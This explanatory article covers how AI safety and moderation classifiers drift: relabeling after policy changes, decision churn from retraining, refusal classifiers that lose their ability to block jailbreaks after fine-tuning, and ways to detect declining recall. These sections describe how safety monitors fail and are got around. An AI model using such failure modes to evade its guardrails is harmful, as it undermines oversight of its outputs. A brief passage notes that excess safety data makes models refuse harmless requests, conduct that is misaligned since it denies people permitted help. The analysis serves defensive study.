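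The result applies only partly to moderation, because a change in the guidelines can make an old label false. "Beetle" is vague but still true of a particular species of beetle, whereas "harmful" is false for a joke the company has decided to allow. In a dataset of street scenes, where some categories had merged as well as split, telling the model how the categories were related did not help (31.04 against 31.05 on the study's measure). The football site could safely keep its old "harmless" labels, but it would have to correct or remove the "harmful" labels on joking threats.

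All of these remedies are easier if the company knows which guidelines each label came from. Knowing only the category name isn't enough. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a Google image classifier, shows pictures that an existing dataset had labeled "violence" but that did not violate Google's policy on violence and gore.

Guidelines can also change within a single labeling project. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labeled a first batch of Bluesky posts, discussed their 31 disagreements, refined the guidelines, and used the refined version for the remaining batches. Every such edit, including the rewrites that followed OpenAI's meetings on disputed cases, creates a new version of the guidelines, even if nobody numbers it.

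A company can also record the specific rule behind each label. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) asked labelers to choose which of 12 guidelines applied to a sentence, without telling them which final label each guideline led to. The researchers then assigned the final labels using a list that matched each guideline to a label. If a company used this method and later decided to allow what guideline 7 describes, it could update every affected label at once by changing one entry in the list.

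The method is slow. Two labelers took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for a pair using ordinary labels. They also agreed less on the guideline (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29 and 0.39 in two batches) than on the final label (0.46 and 0.58). This matters because a labeler who chooses guideline 7 when guideline 8 is correct still produces the right label as long as both lead to "harmful", but that label will be wrong once the company allows the content covered by one of them.

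The method also helps less when a revision adds an exception to a rule, as Meta's did for insults about mental illness. The company would still have to read the posts recorded under that rule, but it could ignore the rest.

Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the labels outside the model. Their system, CaseLaw, compares a new post with a library of 40,000 earlier cases. It retrieves the 16 most similar, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label. After a revision, the company corrects the labels of the affected cases, and the next decision uses the new labels. Average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. The company still has to relabel the cases, and a conventional classifier might have recovered just as well after retraining on the same corrections.

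### Asking for a rule or an opinion

Whether an old label is wrong also depends on what the company asked its labelers to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labeling, in which everyone applies one written standard, from descriptive labeling, in which people give their own views.

In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and agreed with each other 73.90% of the time on average. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.72% of the time. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreed 72.50% of the time, no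 more often than the group giving personal opinions.

Under prescriptive labeling, a stable definition means a post gets the same label until the company changes the guidelines. If two labelers disagree, one has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the company can fix either.

Descriptive labels work more like survey answers, and keeping them stable means asking comparable groups of people the same question. Suppose 30% of people found a certain joke hateful in 2024 and 45% do in 2026. The 2024 labels still accurately record opinion in 2024, and the difference shows how opinion has changed. A classifier trained on the latest answers would change too, without anyone at the company having decided that the joke should be treated differently.

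The answers can also change just because different people do the labeling. A survey needs far more people per post than most labeling projects can afford. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

Social media companies moderate by written policies, so prescriptive labels suit them better. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines can cover every post, so labelers have to use their own judgment on the rest. A company can try to cover those posts by writing longer guidelines.

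### Cisco's 300-line definitions

Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco's AI security business, Cisco AI Defense, take this approach close to its limit in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. For each category of harm, they wrote a long document, which they call a constitution, and had language models do the labeling. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long. It defines harassment as requiring a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior, and it includes a decision procedure, worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

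Cisco had three descriptions of harassment: a public definition, a workbook for human labelers, and a prompt inside its software. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda merged them and settled each contradiction with a written ruling.

They improve the documents in a loop:

1. Models from different companies label the same real conversations.
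2. An AI system takes the conversations on which they disagree, traces each disagreement to a passage in the document, and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the change settled the disagreement without causing new ones.

The accepted changes to the guidelines are deliberate, since a person approves them. These changes also regularly produce new versions of the guidelines. AI labelers make it much cheaper to relabel old data after each revision, because they can reread the current version for every conversation.

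Berlin and Swanda first tested how much the choice of definition matters by having GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety test, under several definitions, including OpenAI's and Meta's. For nonviolent crime, the labels from two definitions differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. For hate speech, a much narrower category, they differed on 3 to 20 per 1,000. A company that swapped one published definition of nonviolent crime for another could change the labels on half its data without changing the category's name.

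Next they compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). All six had the full document and judged whether the user intended harm. The table gives, for each group, the number of conversations per 1,000 on which its three members did not all agree.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

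For harassment, the difference between the people and the models is about two conversations out of 392. For nonviolent crime it is large, with the people disagreeing on roughly 118 conversations and the models on 33, but much of this difference may come from a single misunderstanding. About 100 of the conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted movie for free. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four people who labeled the full set did not flag it. If these requests make up most of the 118, the people agreed about as well as the models on everything else, and one reminder about piracy might have closed most of the gap.

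GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 judged harassing intent in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, but on only 0.4 when given the full document, a 57-fold reduction. This was the best result among many comparisons. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, well within the margin of error.

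Some of the reduction may also come from a narrower definition. Under the harassment document, labelers flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and they exclude cases such as fiction with no real target. Labeling one sample this way produced only 16 positive cases. Two models that flag almost nothing have few opportunities to disagree, whether or not they apply the same concept of harassment.

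The method also requires a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano flagged the conversation in 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, often because it reacted to harmful words and did not apply the exclusions.

Models can agree on a wrong label. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and the loop can't catch a mistake they all make because it only examines conversations they disagree on. Berlin and Swanda use models from three companies to reduce this risk, and they acknowledge that disagreement alone may not reveal rare edge cases. Their employer has a commercial interest in the method. They have not released the documents, because these describe harmful behavior in detail, so outsiders can't check the rulings.

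Their own results show that models could follow a rule consistently and still mislabel conversations. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and models following it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 missed conversations, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human labelers had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models following a later version still missed 48%.

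Berlin and Swanda concluded that the first harassment document was too narrow, but when most of their labelers did not treat piracy as a crime, they blamed the labelers and kept the rule. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they depend on a judgment about what harassment and crime should include, which Berlin and Swanda could not have gotten from any measure of agreement.

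## What retraining does to individual decisions

Even after a company settles what its policy means, corrects its labels and retrains its classifier, the new version may decide many items differently for reasons unrelated to the policy. These changes may not affect accuracy at all, though accuracy is the usual test of a new version.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose the football site tests an old and a new version of its classifier on 1,000 comments with known labels. Each version makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate, but they have only 40 mistakes in common.

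| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two versions disagree on 120 comments. The old version was right about 60 of them and the new version is right about the other 60, so their overall accuracy is the same. But the site may now block someone's joke that it would have allowed last week.

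Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn as the share of items on which two versions decide differently, which is 12% here. They point out that an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% can have churn from 1% to 19%. At 1%, the new version fixes a few old mistakes and changes nothing else. At 19%, it fixes every old mistake and makes new ones on 9% of items.

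Churn includes improvements, whereas the negative flip rate counts only the damage. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of all items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For the football site, the rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of items that the old version got right, which would make the rate 60 out of 900, or 6.7%.

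Churn, unlike the negative flip rate, can be measured without correct labels. A company can run both versions on a large amount of unlabeled traffic and pay people to label only the disagreements, as Cormier and colleagues recommend. The fewer unnecessary flips, the easier it is to tell whether an update helped. Among 100 disagreements, the new version has to be right about at least 59 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Among 1,000, it has to be right about at least 527, and someone has to label all 1,000.

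For moderation, the direction of each flip matters too. The negative flip rate is 6% whether the 60 newly wrong decisions are all jokes that the site now blocks or all threats that it now allows.

### Random seeds

When engineers fine-tune a language model to detect toxic comments, a number called the random seed determines the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. The choice of seed is arbitrary, but it affects which comments the finished classifier blocks.

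Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model of the same design. For roughly 30% of test items, at least two versions gave conflicting decisions. On one large dataset the figure was 34%, ranging from 20% for misogynistic or misandrist statements to 38% for statements about race. The versions conflicted even on some items that human labelers had agreed on unanimously.

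A company that retrains once should expect less churn than these figures suggest. An item counts toward the 30% even if only one of the 35 versions labels it differently, and two versions picked at random would disagree on such an item only about 6% of the time. Gomez and colleagues also deliberately used datasets that are hard for toxicity classifiers, and their models were much smaller than the language models that now label content.

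Two versions of a classifier can disagree on many individual decisions. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

Items that score near the threshold are the most likely to flip. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two training runs become less likely to disagree on an item as both become more confident about it. The remark about slapping the referee, which scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60, could easily fall below it after the site repeats the same training. But *ELODI* (2022) points out that newly wrong decisions also include high-confidence mistakes, so confidence is an imperfect guide to which decisions will flip.

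Training the classifier a second time and comparing the two runs helps predict which decisions will flip in later retraining. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested this on eight datasets, using a random resample of the training data for each run. On every dataset, disagreement between two runs predicted later flips better than a single model's uncertainty did. A second run also gives the company a baseline for judging updates. If repeating the same training flips the decisions on 4% of comments and a planned update flips 5%, chance may account for most of the update's flips.

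### New data that displaces the old

A classifier can also lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Training on new examples changes the same weights that handled the old ones, and if the old examples are no longer in the training data, nothing corrects the classifier when it starts getting them wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Refusal classifiers are particularly at risk because companies have to update them quickly when people find new ways around them.

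*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measured forgetting in a small refusal classifier after updates on ten new kinds of attack. The classifier was retested on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe, and scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Median F1 was 80% after updates that changed all of the classifier's weights, and 85% after updates that trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation). With low-rank adaptation, F1 barely moved during the updates.

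The F1 of 80% may overstate how well the classifier worked. A classifier that blocked all 954 prompts would have 100% recall and 67% precision, for an F1 of 80.3% if the developers calculated it for unsafe prompts, as is usual. The updates consisted entirely of unsafe prompts, so changing all the weights may have taught the classifier to block nearly everything. The developers went back to the same starting version before each kind of attack, so these F1 scores don't show whether forgetting accumulates over many updates.

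*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss. The researchers fine-tuned three refusal classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions. One classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and none afterwards.

That result is somewhat doubtful because the test had only 20 harmful prompts and the researchers identified refusals by searching for keywords. By this measure, Meta's LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts before the fine-tuning and 15% after it, so the search probably missed many of the classifiers' verdicts. Several measures of Granite Guardian's internal activity also fell to zero, which could mean that the training run broke the model.

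A broader test of a third classifier, WildGuard, is more believable. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded, as judged by LlamaGuard, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Success rates rose from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking but fell from 10% to zero for fraud, though each category apparently had very few prompts.

Hossain and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The success rate fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. This is good for safety if it holds up, but it also means the penalty did not keep the old boundary in place. The success rates cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless ones the repaired classifier would block.

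Companies can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns language models rather than their classifiers, cites evidence that this reduces harmful responses, but that too many old safety examples make a model refuse more harmless requests. It also found that how much safety a model loses depends on the order in which it learns new tasks. For a classifier, the old examples would also need labels that match the current guidelines.

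Another approach is to divide the work among specialist classifiers. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a router sends each conversation to one or more specialists. When a new type of threat appears, they train a new specialist and update the router, leaving the other specialists unchanged. In a simulation that introduced five types of threat one after another, the system preserved its ability to identify specific harms better than single classifiers fine-tuned on each type in turn.

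Part of that advantage may come from the router's training, which included a 20% sample of data from all the types. Decisions can also change even if the specialists don't. If the updated router stops sending a certain kind of threat to the right specialist, the system will miss it even though the specialist would still have caught it.

*LiSA* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping the classifier fixed and storing corrections in a separate memory of policies. New corrections can still change other decisions, but a company could look up which stored policy was responsible.

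Adding a new category can also disturb decisions about the old ones. In some classifiers, the probabilities of all categories must add up to 1, so a new category takes probability away from the others. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) studied this problem in image labeling. Its main measure, coverage, is how often the correct label is among those a system rates as plausible. After new labels became available, coverage could stay almost the same while decisions about old labels changed widely.

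### A moved threshold

Because a new version scores items differently, engineers often choose a new threshold when they retrain. Suppose the football site's old classifier blocks 500 of 10,000 comments at a threshold of 0.60. The new version blocks 620 at 0.60, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.66 to bring the number back to 500.

The unchanged total means only that the number of newly blocked comments equals the number of newly allowed ones. There could be none of each or 500 of each.

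The direction of the flips helps identify their cause. Raising the threshold on a fixed set of scores can only allow more comments, so any newly blocked comments must result from the new scores. The engineer can separate the two effects further by comparing the versions at 0.60 and then moving the new version's threshold to 0.66.

A company that only wants to become stricter or more lenient may not need to retrain. *FlexGuard* (2026) criticizes the many moderation models that give a yes-or-no answer, because they adapt poorly when a platform changes how strictly it enforces its rules. It proposes continuous risk scores instead. With these, a company can change its strictness by moving the threshold, and it can list every affected item in advance.

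### A replaced base model

Some safety classifiers depend on a language model that turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small classifier then learns to identify harmful comments from their embeddings. If a company replaces the language model but keeps the classifier, the same comment produces different numbers, and the classifier may mislabel the comment.

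Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this risk in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They embedded 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen language models and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier.

The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only confidence could therefore miss the failure.

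Sahoo and colleagues say that the collapse occurs at a noise level of σ = 0.02, which they describe as turning the embeddings by about 1°. This does not match their formula, which adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. One of their models has 896 coordinates, so the calculation for its embeddings is:

1. Length of the noise: 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.
2. Length of the original embedding: 1.
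3. Angle between the old and new embeddings: arctan(0.60 ÷ 1) ≈ 31°.

The third step works because random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding. Turning the embedding by about 1° would require noise with a total length of 0.02. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier fails after a large disturbance, not a tiny one.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried rotating the embeddings and adding one fixed vector to all of them. At σ = 0.02, these changes turn an embedding by only one or two degrees. Sahoo and colleagues report that both changes reduced ROC-AUC to around 50% at the highest noise level. The result for the fixed vector is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the ranking of the comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC, should hardly change.

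Synthetic noise also imitates a model update poorly. Random noise destroys information about each comment, while a new language model may encode the same information differently. A classifier trained on the old encoding could fail completely and then recover after retraining. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not reflect real updates and that the size of real changes is unknown. Their advice to retrain and test the classifier with every model update is still sensible.

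Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a small classifier, called a probe, that screens every exchange by reading the Claude model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. When Anthropic replaces the Claude model, it presumably has to retrain the probe, because the new model's internal activity will differ.

Replacing a language model that makes the decisions itself also changes some decisions. Sheng and Lu studied real updates to open-weight models, though on exams, mathematics and programming rather than moderation. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the ones their predecessors had solved. The old model's confidence did not fully explain which answers would become wrong, and no other single signal was the best predictor for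 every task and update.

### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Engineers can reduce flips by penalizing a new version when it departs from the old one. Yan and colleagues still found negative flips when they started training from the old version's weights, so that step alone does not prevent them.

The method that Cormier and colleagues tested changes the scores the new classifier learns to produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, with both of the method's settings at 0.5, it works like this:

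- If the old version was right about a training example, the target is halfway between its score and the correct label.
- If the old version was wrong, the target is halfway between 0.5 and the correct label.

If the referee message keeps its old "harmful" label (1) in the training data, the old version's score of 0.62 counts as correct, and the new target is (0.62 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.81. If the site has updated the label to "harmless" (0), the old version counts as wrong, so 0.5 replaces its score and the target is (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25. The method protects the old version's decisions wherever they match the labels, so a company that forgets to update its labels will reinforce the old policy.

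Cormier and colleagues tried the method on three datasets with three learning algorithms each. It reduced churn in all nine cases, typically by about 20% and at most by 46%, with little effect on accuracy. Giving the old scores more weight reduces churn further, but they warn that it also makes the new version "less sensitive to good changes".

Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

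**total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β × c) × d**

Here d is the distance between the two versions' outputs for an example, c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With their preferred settings, α = 1 and β = 5, departing from a correct old answer is penalized six times as heavily as departing from a wrong one. They call this focal distillation. Ordinary distillation, an older method, sets β to 0, so it penalizes both kinds of departure equally.

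Yan and colleagues report error rates and negative flip rates for an image classifier, from which we can calculate how many of the old version's mistakes each method fixes. The following table converts the rates to counts per 10,000 images, of which the old version got 3,024 wrong.

| Training method | Newly wrong | Newly right | Still wrong | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 644 | 639 | 2,385 | 3,029 |
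| Ordinary distillation | 390 | 302 | 2,722 | 3,112 |
| Focal distillation | 235 | 212 | 2,812 | 3,047 |

Focal distillation prevents almost two-thirds of the new mistakes, but it also prevents about two-thirds of the corrections. In this test the trade is worthwhile, because both versions had the same design and training data and most of the corrections were due to chance. Losing corrections matters more when the new version is actually better. In a test with a larger new model, the distillation penalty reduced newly wrong answers from 489 to 290 per 10,000, but newly right answers fell from 928 to 682.

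The penalty is much less effective when it is applied only where the old version was right, which might otherwise be a way to avoid this drawback. When Yan and colleagues restricted it this way, by setting α to 0 and β to 1, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.44% to 5.25%, compared with 2.35% for their preferred settings. They conclude that the new version has to learn the old one's behavior from all the examples, including those the old one got wrong.

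Averaging many models reduces flips without this compromise. When Yan and colleagues used groups of 16 models for both versions, the negative flip rate was 1.70% and overall accuracy also improved. But running 16 models for every decision is too expensive for most companies, so *ELODI* tries to get the same benefit from a single model.

A company can also keep the old version running alongside the new one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) proposes choosing between them for each item, based on their confidence. Sheng and Lu tested a similar approach, in which the old model decides items whose decisions seem likely to flip. Either approach is risky after a policy change, because the old version may apply an outdated rule with high confidence.

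### The biology classifier on Fable 5

Sometimes a company retrains a classifier specifically to change thousands of its decisions, as Anthropic did with the biology classifier on Fable 5. The first version was broad because harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

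For the August 2026 update, Anthropic based the new training data on the classifier's rewritten rules, which it calls a constitution. The announcement doesn't explain how the company produced the data, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its general approach of generating synthetic examples from a constitution. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. People write rules about what is allowed and what is not. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.
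2. A language model writes many examples that illustrate the rules.
3. Each example gets its label from the rule it illustrates.
4. The classifier trains on the labeled examples.

After rewriting a rule, the company can have a language model generate new examples instead of searching old data for labels that have become wrong. But the model may misunderstand a vague rule and repeat the misunderstanding in thousands of examples. The requests it invents may also differ from those people really send.

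After the update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model because they could serve good or bad purposes. Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests, and gives no miss rate or false-positive rate.

The 85% drop in biology requests sent to the weaker model can't fill that gap. In an invented example, the old classifier rerouts 10,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. Two possible replacements both reduce the total by 85%:

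| | Old classifier | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests rerouted | 9,900 | 1,401 | 1,450 |
| Harmful requests rerouted | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| All requests rerouted | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Replacement A misses one of the harmful requests, and replacement B misses half of them. The word "generally" presumably rules out B, but it would be compatible with missing 5% or even 10% of them.

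To judge the update, an outsider would need both versions' results on the same test requests, reported separately for harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful ones. The most important number is how many harmful requests the old version caught and the new one misses. Test size also matters, because if the new version caught all of 30 harmful requests, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, while catching all of 300 would put the upper limit at about 1%. Results from people trying to get around each version would also help, since ordinary test requests may be easier to catch.

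Anthropic has published comparable figures before. It reported that its next-generation classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Attackers would learn very little about which requests get through from an overall miss rate for the biology classifier, though the company may worry that detailed results by topic would help them find weak points.

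## How changing traffic degrades a classifier, and how to detect it

A classifier can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the content it checks keeps changing. News introduces new words, and people find new ways to insult each other. A company can notice some of these changes by monitoring incoming content. Others can be detected only when someone labels new content, including content the classifier allowed.

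### Measured decay

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained classifiers on comments sent to a large German newspaper, using the moderators' decisions as labels. One classifier learned from comments from November 2018 to November 2019. Its F1 fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. By then, readers were writing about "corona" and "lockdown", words missing from its training data.

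Outdated training data explains only part of this drop. The score of a comparison classifier, with about a third of its training data from the later months, also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572. The gap between the two classifiers grew from 0.038 to 0.099. The June comments were probably harder for both to classify.

In a second test, Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on four-month blocks of comments. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 on later blocks but by little or nothing on earlier ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in how well language models predict text from other years. A new classifier's results on old comments are therefore likely to overstate how well it will perform on later ones.

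Other studies found classifiers getting worse over time. Justen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which the F1 scores of two classifiers of Italian tweets fell by 0.227 and 0.284 within six months. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a historical dictionary of hate terms, reports that such studies consistently find sharp drops in performance. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier that was not retrained went from missing 0.2% of malicious chatbot prompts to missing 5.5% in nine months. The study assumed that the correct label for a given prompt never changed.

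A falling score doesn't always mean that a classifier has decayed. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones over the period. The paper suggests that the models rely on outdated associations, such as linking "gammon" with ham rather than with the political insult.

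A base-rate shift explains most of the pattern better. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it called everything harmless. If h is the share of harmless posts, such a model's F1 on harmless posts is 2h ÷ (1 + h). Its score rose from 0.671 to 0.828, so hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% of the sample to 29%. With those shares, we can work back from the published F1 scores to each model's recall and false-positive rate:

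| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: F1 on hateful posts | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o: recall | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-4o: false-positive rate | 31% | 36% |
| Perspective API: F1 on hateful posts | 0.494 | 0.443 |
| Perspective API: recall | 35% | 34% |
| Perspective API: false-positive rate | 8% | 8% |

These estimates are rough, since the 2017 sample seems to have had only about 100 posts. But they suggest that GPT-4o found hateful posts about as well in 2022 as in 2017, and that its F1 fell mainly because hateful posts were rarer.

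Di Bonaventura and colleagues have better evidence that new words can change a model's label. They used 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one used a recently coined word or sense. GPT-4o labelled the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. An ordinary synonym might also have changed some of these labels, but the experiment did not test this.

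Some years are also harder to classify than others. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested a Persian hate-speech model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023. The model's F1 was 88 out of 100 on tweets from 2022 and 58 on tweets from 2013. Its training period explains little of this gap, since GPT-5, without any special training, scored 91 and 60, and even a model trained on tweets from every year scored only 64 on 2013.

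### Harm that nobody reviews

A company can measure recall only if it knows about the harmful items its classifier missed. If reviewers see only what the classifier flags or users report, they never label the rest, which is called the selective-label problem.

The audit of Bluesky by Singh and colleagues shows how large the unseen part can be. They found 27 harmful posts in a random 1,000, of which Bluesky had labeled six. All six were in categories that Bluesky labels automatically, such as pornography. Another 17 were in categories that depend on human moderators, such as rudeness and threats, and Bluesky had labeled none of them. Moderators in these categories mostly see posts that someone has reported.

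In an invented example, the football site's classifier catches every familiar insult but misses a new coded one. The site receives 500 harmful comments each month and reviews only the comments it blocks.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar insults, all blocked | 400 | 300 |
| Coded insults, all allowed | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful comments that reviewers see | 400 | 300 |
| Actual recall | 80% | 60% |

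In the site's own records, abuse appears to have fallen by a quarter. Retraining on the reviewed comments won't help, because they contain no coded insults. It may make things worse if engineers assume that unreported comments are harmless and add them to the training data, because the next classifier will then learn to allow the coded insults. Reviewers also correct wrongful blocks but not missed abuse, so each round of retraining can make the classifier more lenient without anyone deciding that it should be.

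One remedy is to search for content similar to known harm. Singh and colleagues started with 336 images that Bluesky had labeled and found the most similar unlabeled post for each. Thirty-six of these posts were harmful. In 22 of them, the image classifier had detected something but scored it below the threshold, and in the other 14, Bluesky had no rule for what the classifier had detected. A search like this can't find harm unlike anything the company already knows about.

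Random sampling can, but it is expensive when harm is rare. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, 10,000 labels yield about ten harmful posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest gets more from each label. It gives each item a sampling weight:

**w = C × (s + ε)**

C is the number of times people saw the item that day, s is the item's score from an existing safety classifier, and ε is a small number that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. An AI model labels the sampled items. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts a hundred times as much as one with a 1-in-10 chance. This corrects for deliberately oversampling high-scoring items.

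The harmful share of the sample was 6 to 11 times higher with this method than with weighting by views alone. The method also still works when the classifier that produces s decays. In a simulation with a severely degraded score, the estimated prevalence stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. A decayed classifier can therefore still help a company estimate how much harm it is missing, though the company needs more labels to get the same precision.

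### Distance between old and new content

The cheapest way to detect a change is to compare the content arriving now with the content on which the classifier was known to work. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P and Q give the frequency of each feature, such as a short sequence of letters, in the old and new content, and let M be the average of the two. Then:

**distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))**

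The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two collections have nothing in common.

Suppose the football site measures only the language of each comment. If Portuguese rises from 0% to 20% of comments, P is (1, 0), Q is (0.8, 0.2) and M is (0.9, 0.1), so the distance is about 0.33. If the site instead tracks a coded insult that rises from 0% to 0.1% of comments, the distance is only 0.02, although the insult may matter far more.

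This method detects large input shifts. It can also detect a base-rate shift if the extra harmful comments change the overall wording enough. But a large distance isn't necessarily a problem. For example, a World Cup changes the vocabulary of a football site without making its classifier worse at recognizing threats.

### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A company can also monitor q, the share of items that its classifier flags. With π for the harmful share, TPR for recall (the true-positive rate) and FPR for the false-positive rate, flagged items come from two sources:

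**q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR**

Solving for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

**π = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)**

If the classifier flags 5% of items, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the estimated share of harmful items is π = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 3.4%. If the flag rate rises to 6%, the estimate rises to 4.5%. The estimated share of harmful items has increased by a third, while the flag rate has increased by a fifth.

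The formula is right for a pure base-rate shift, in which recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If the classifier has decayed, the same flag rate of 5% can mean very different things:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Actual harmful share when q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 2% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 3% | 2.3% |

A company that keeps using its old error rates will report 3.4% in every row. To avoid this, it has to keep measuring those rates on newly labeled content, so the method loses much of the appeal of running on flags alone.

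When harm is rare, false positives can make up much of what gets flagged, even if the false-positive rate is low. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise using the formula once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. When a sudden increase triggers an alert, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before concluding that harm has risen.

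### Cumulative-sum tests

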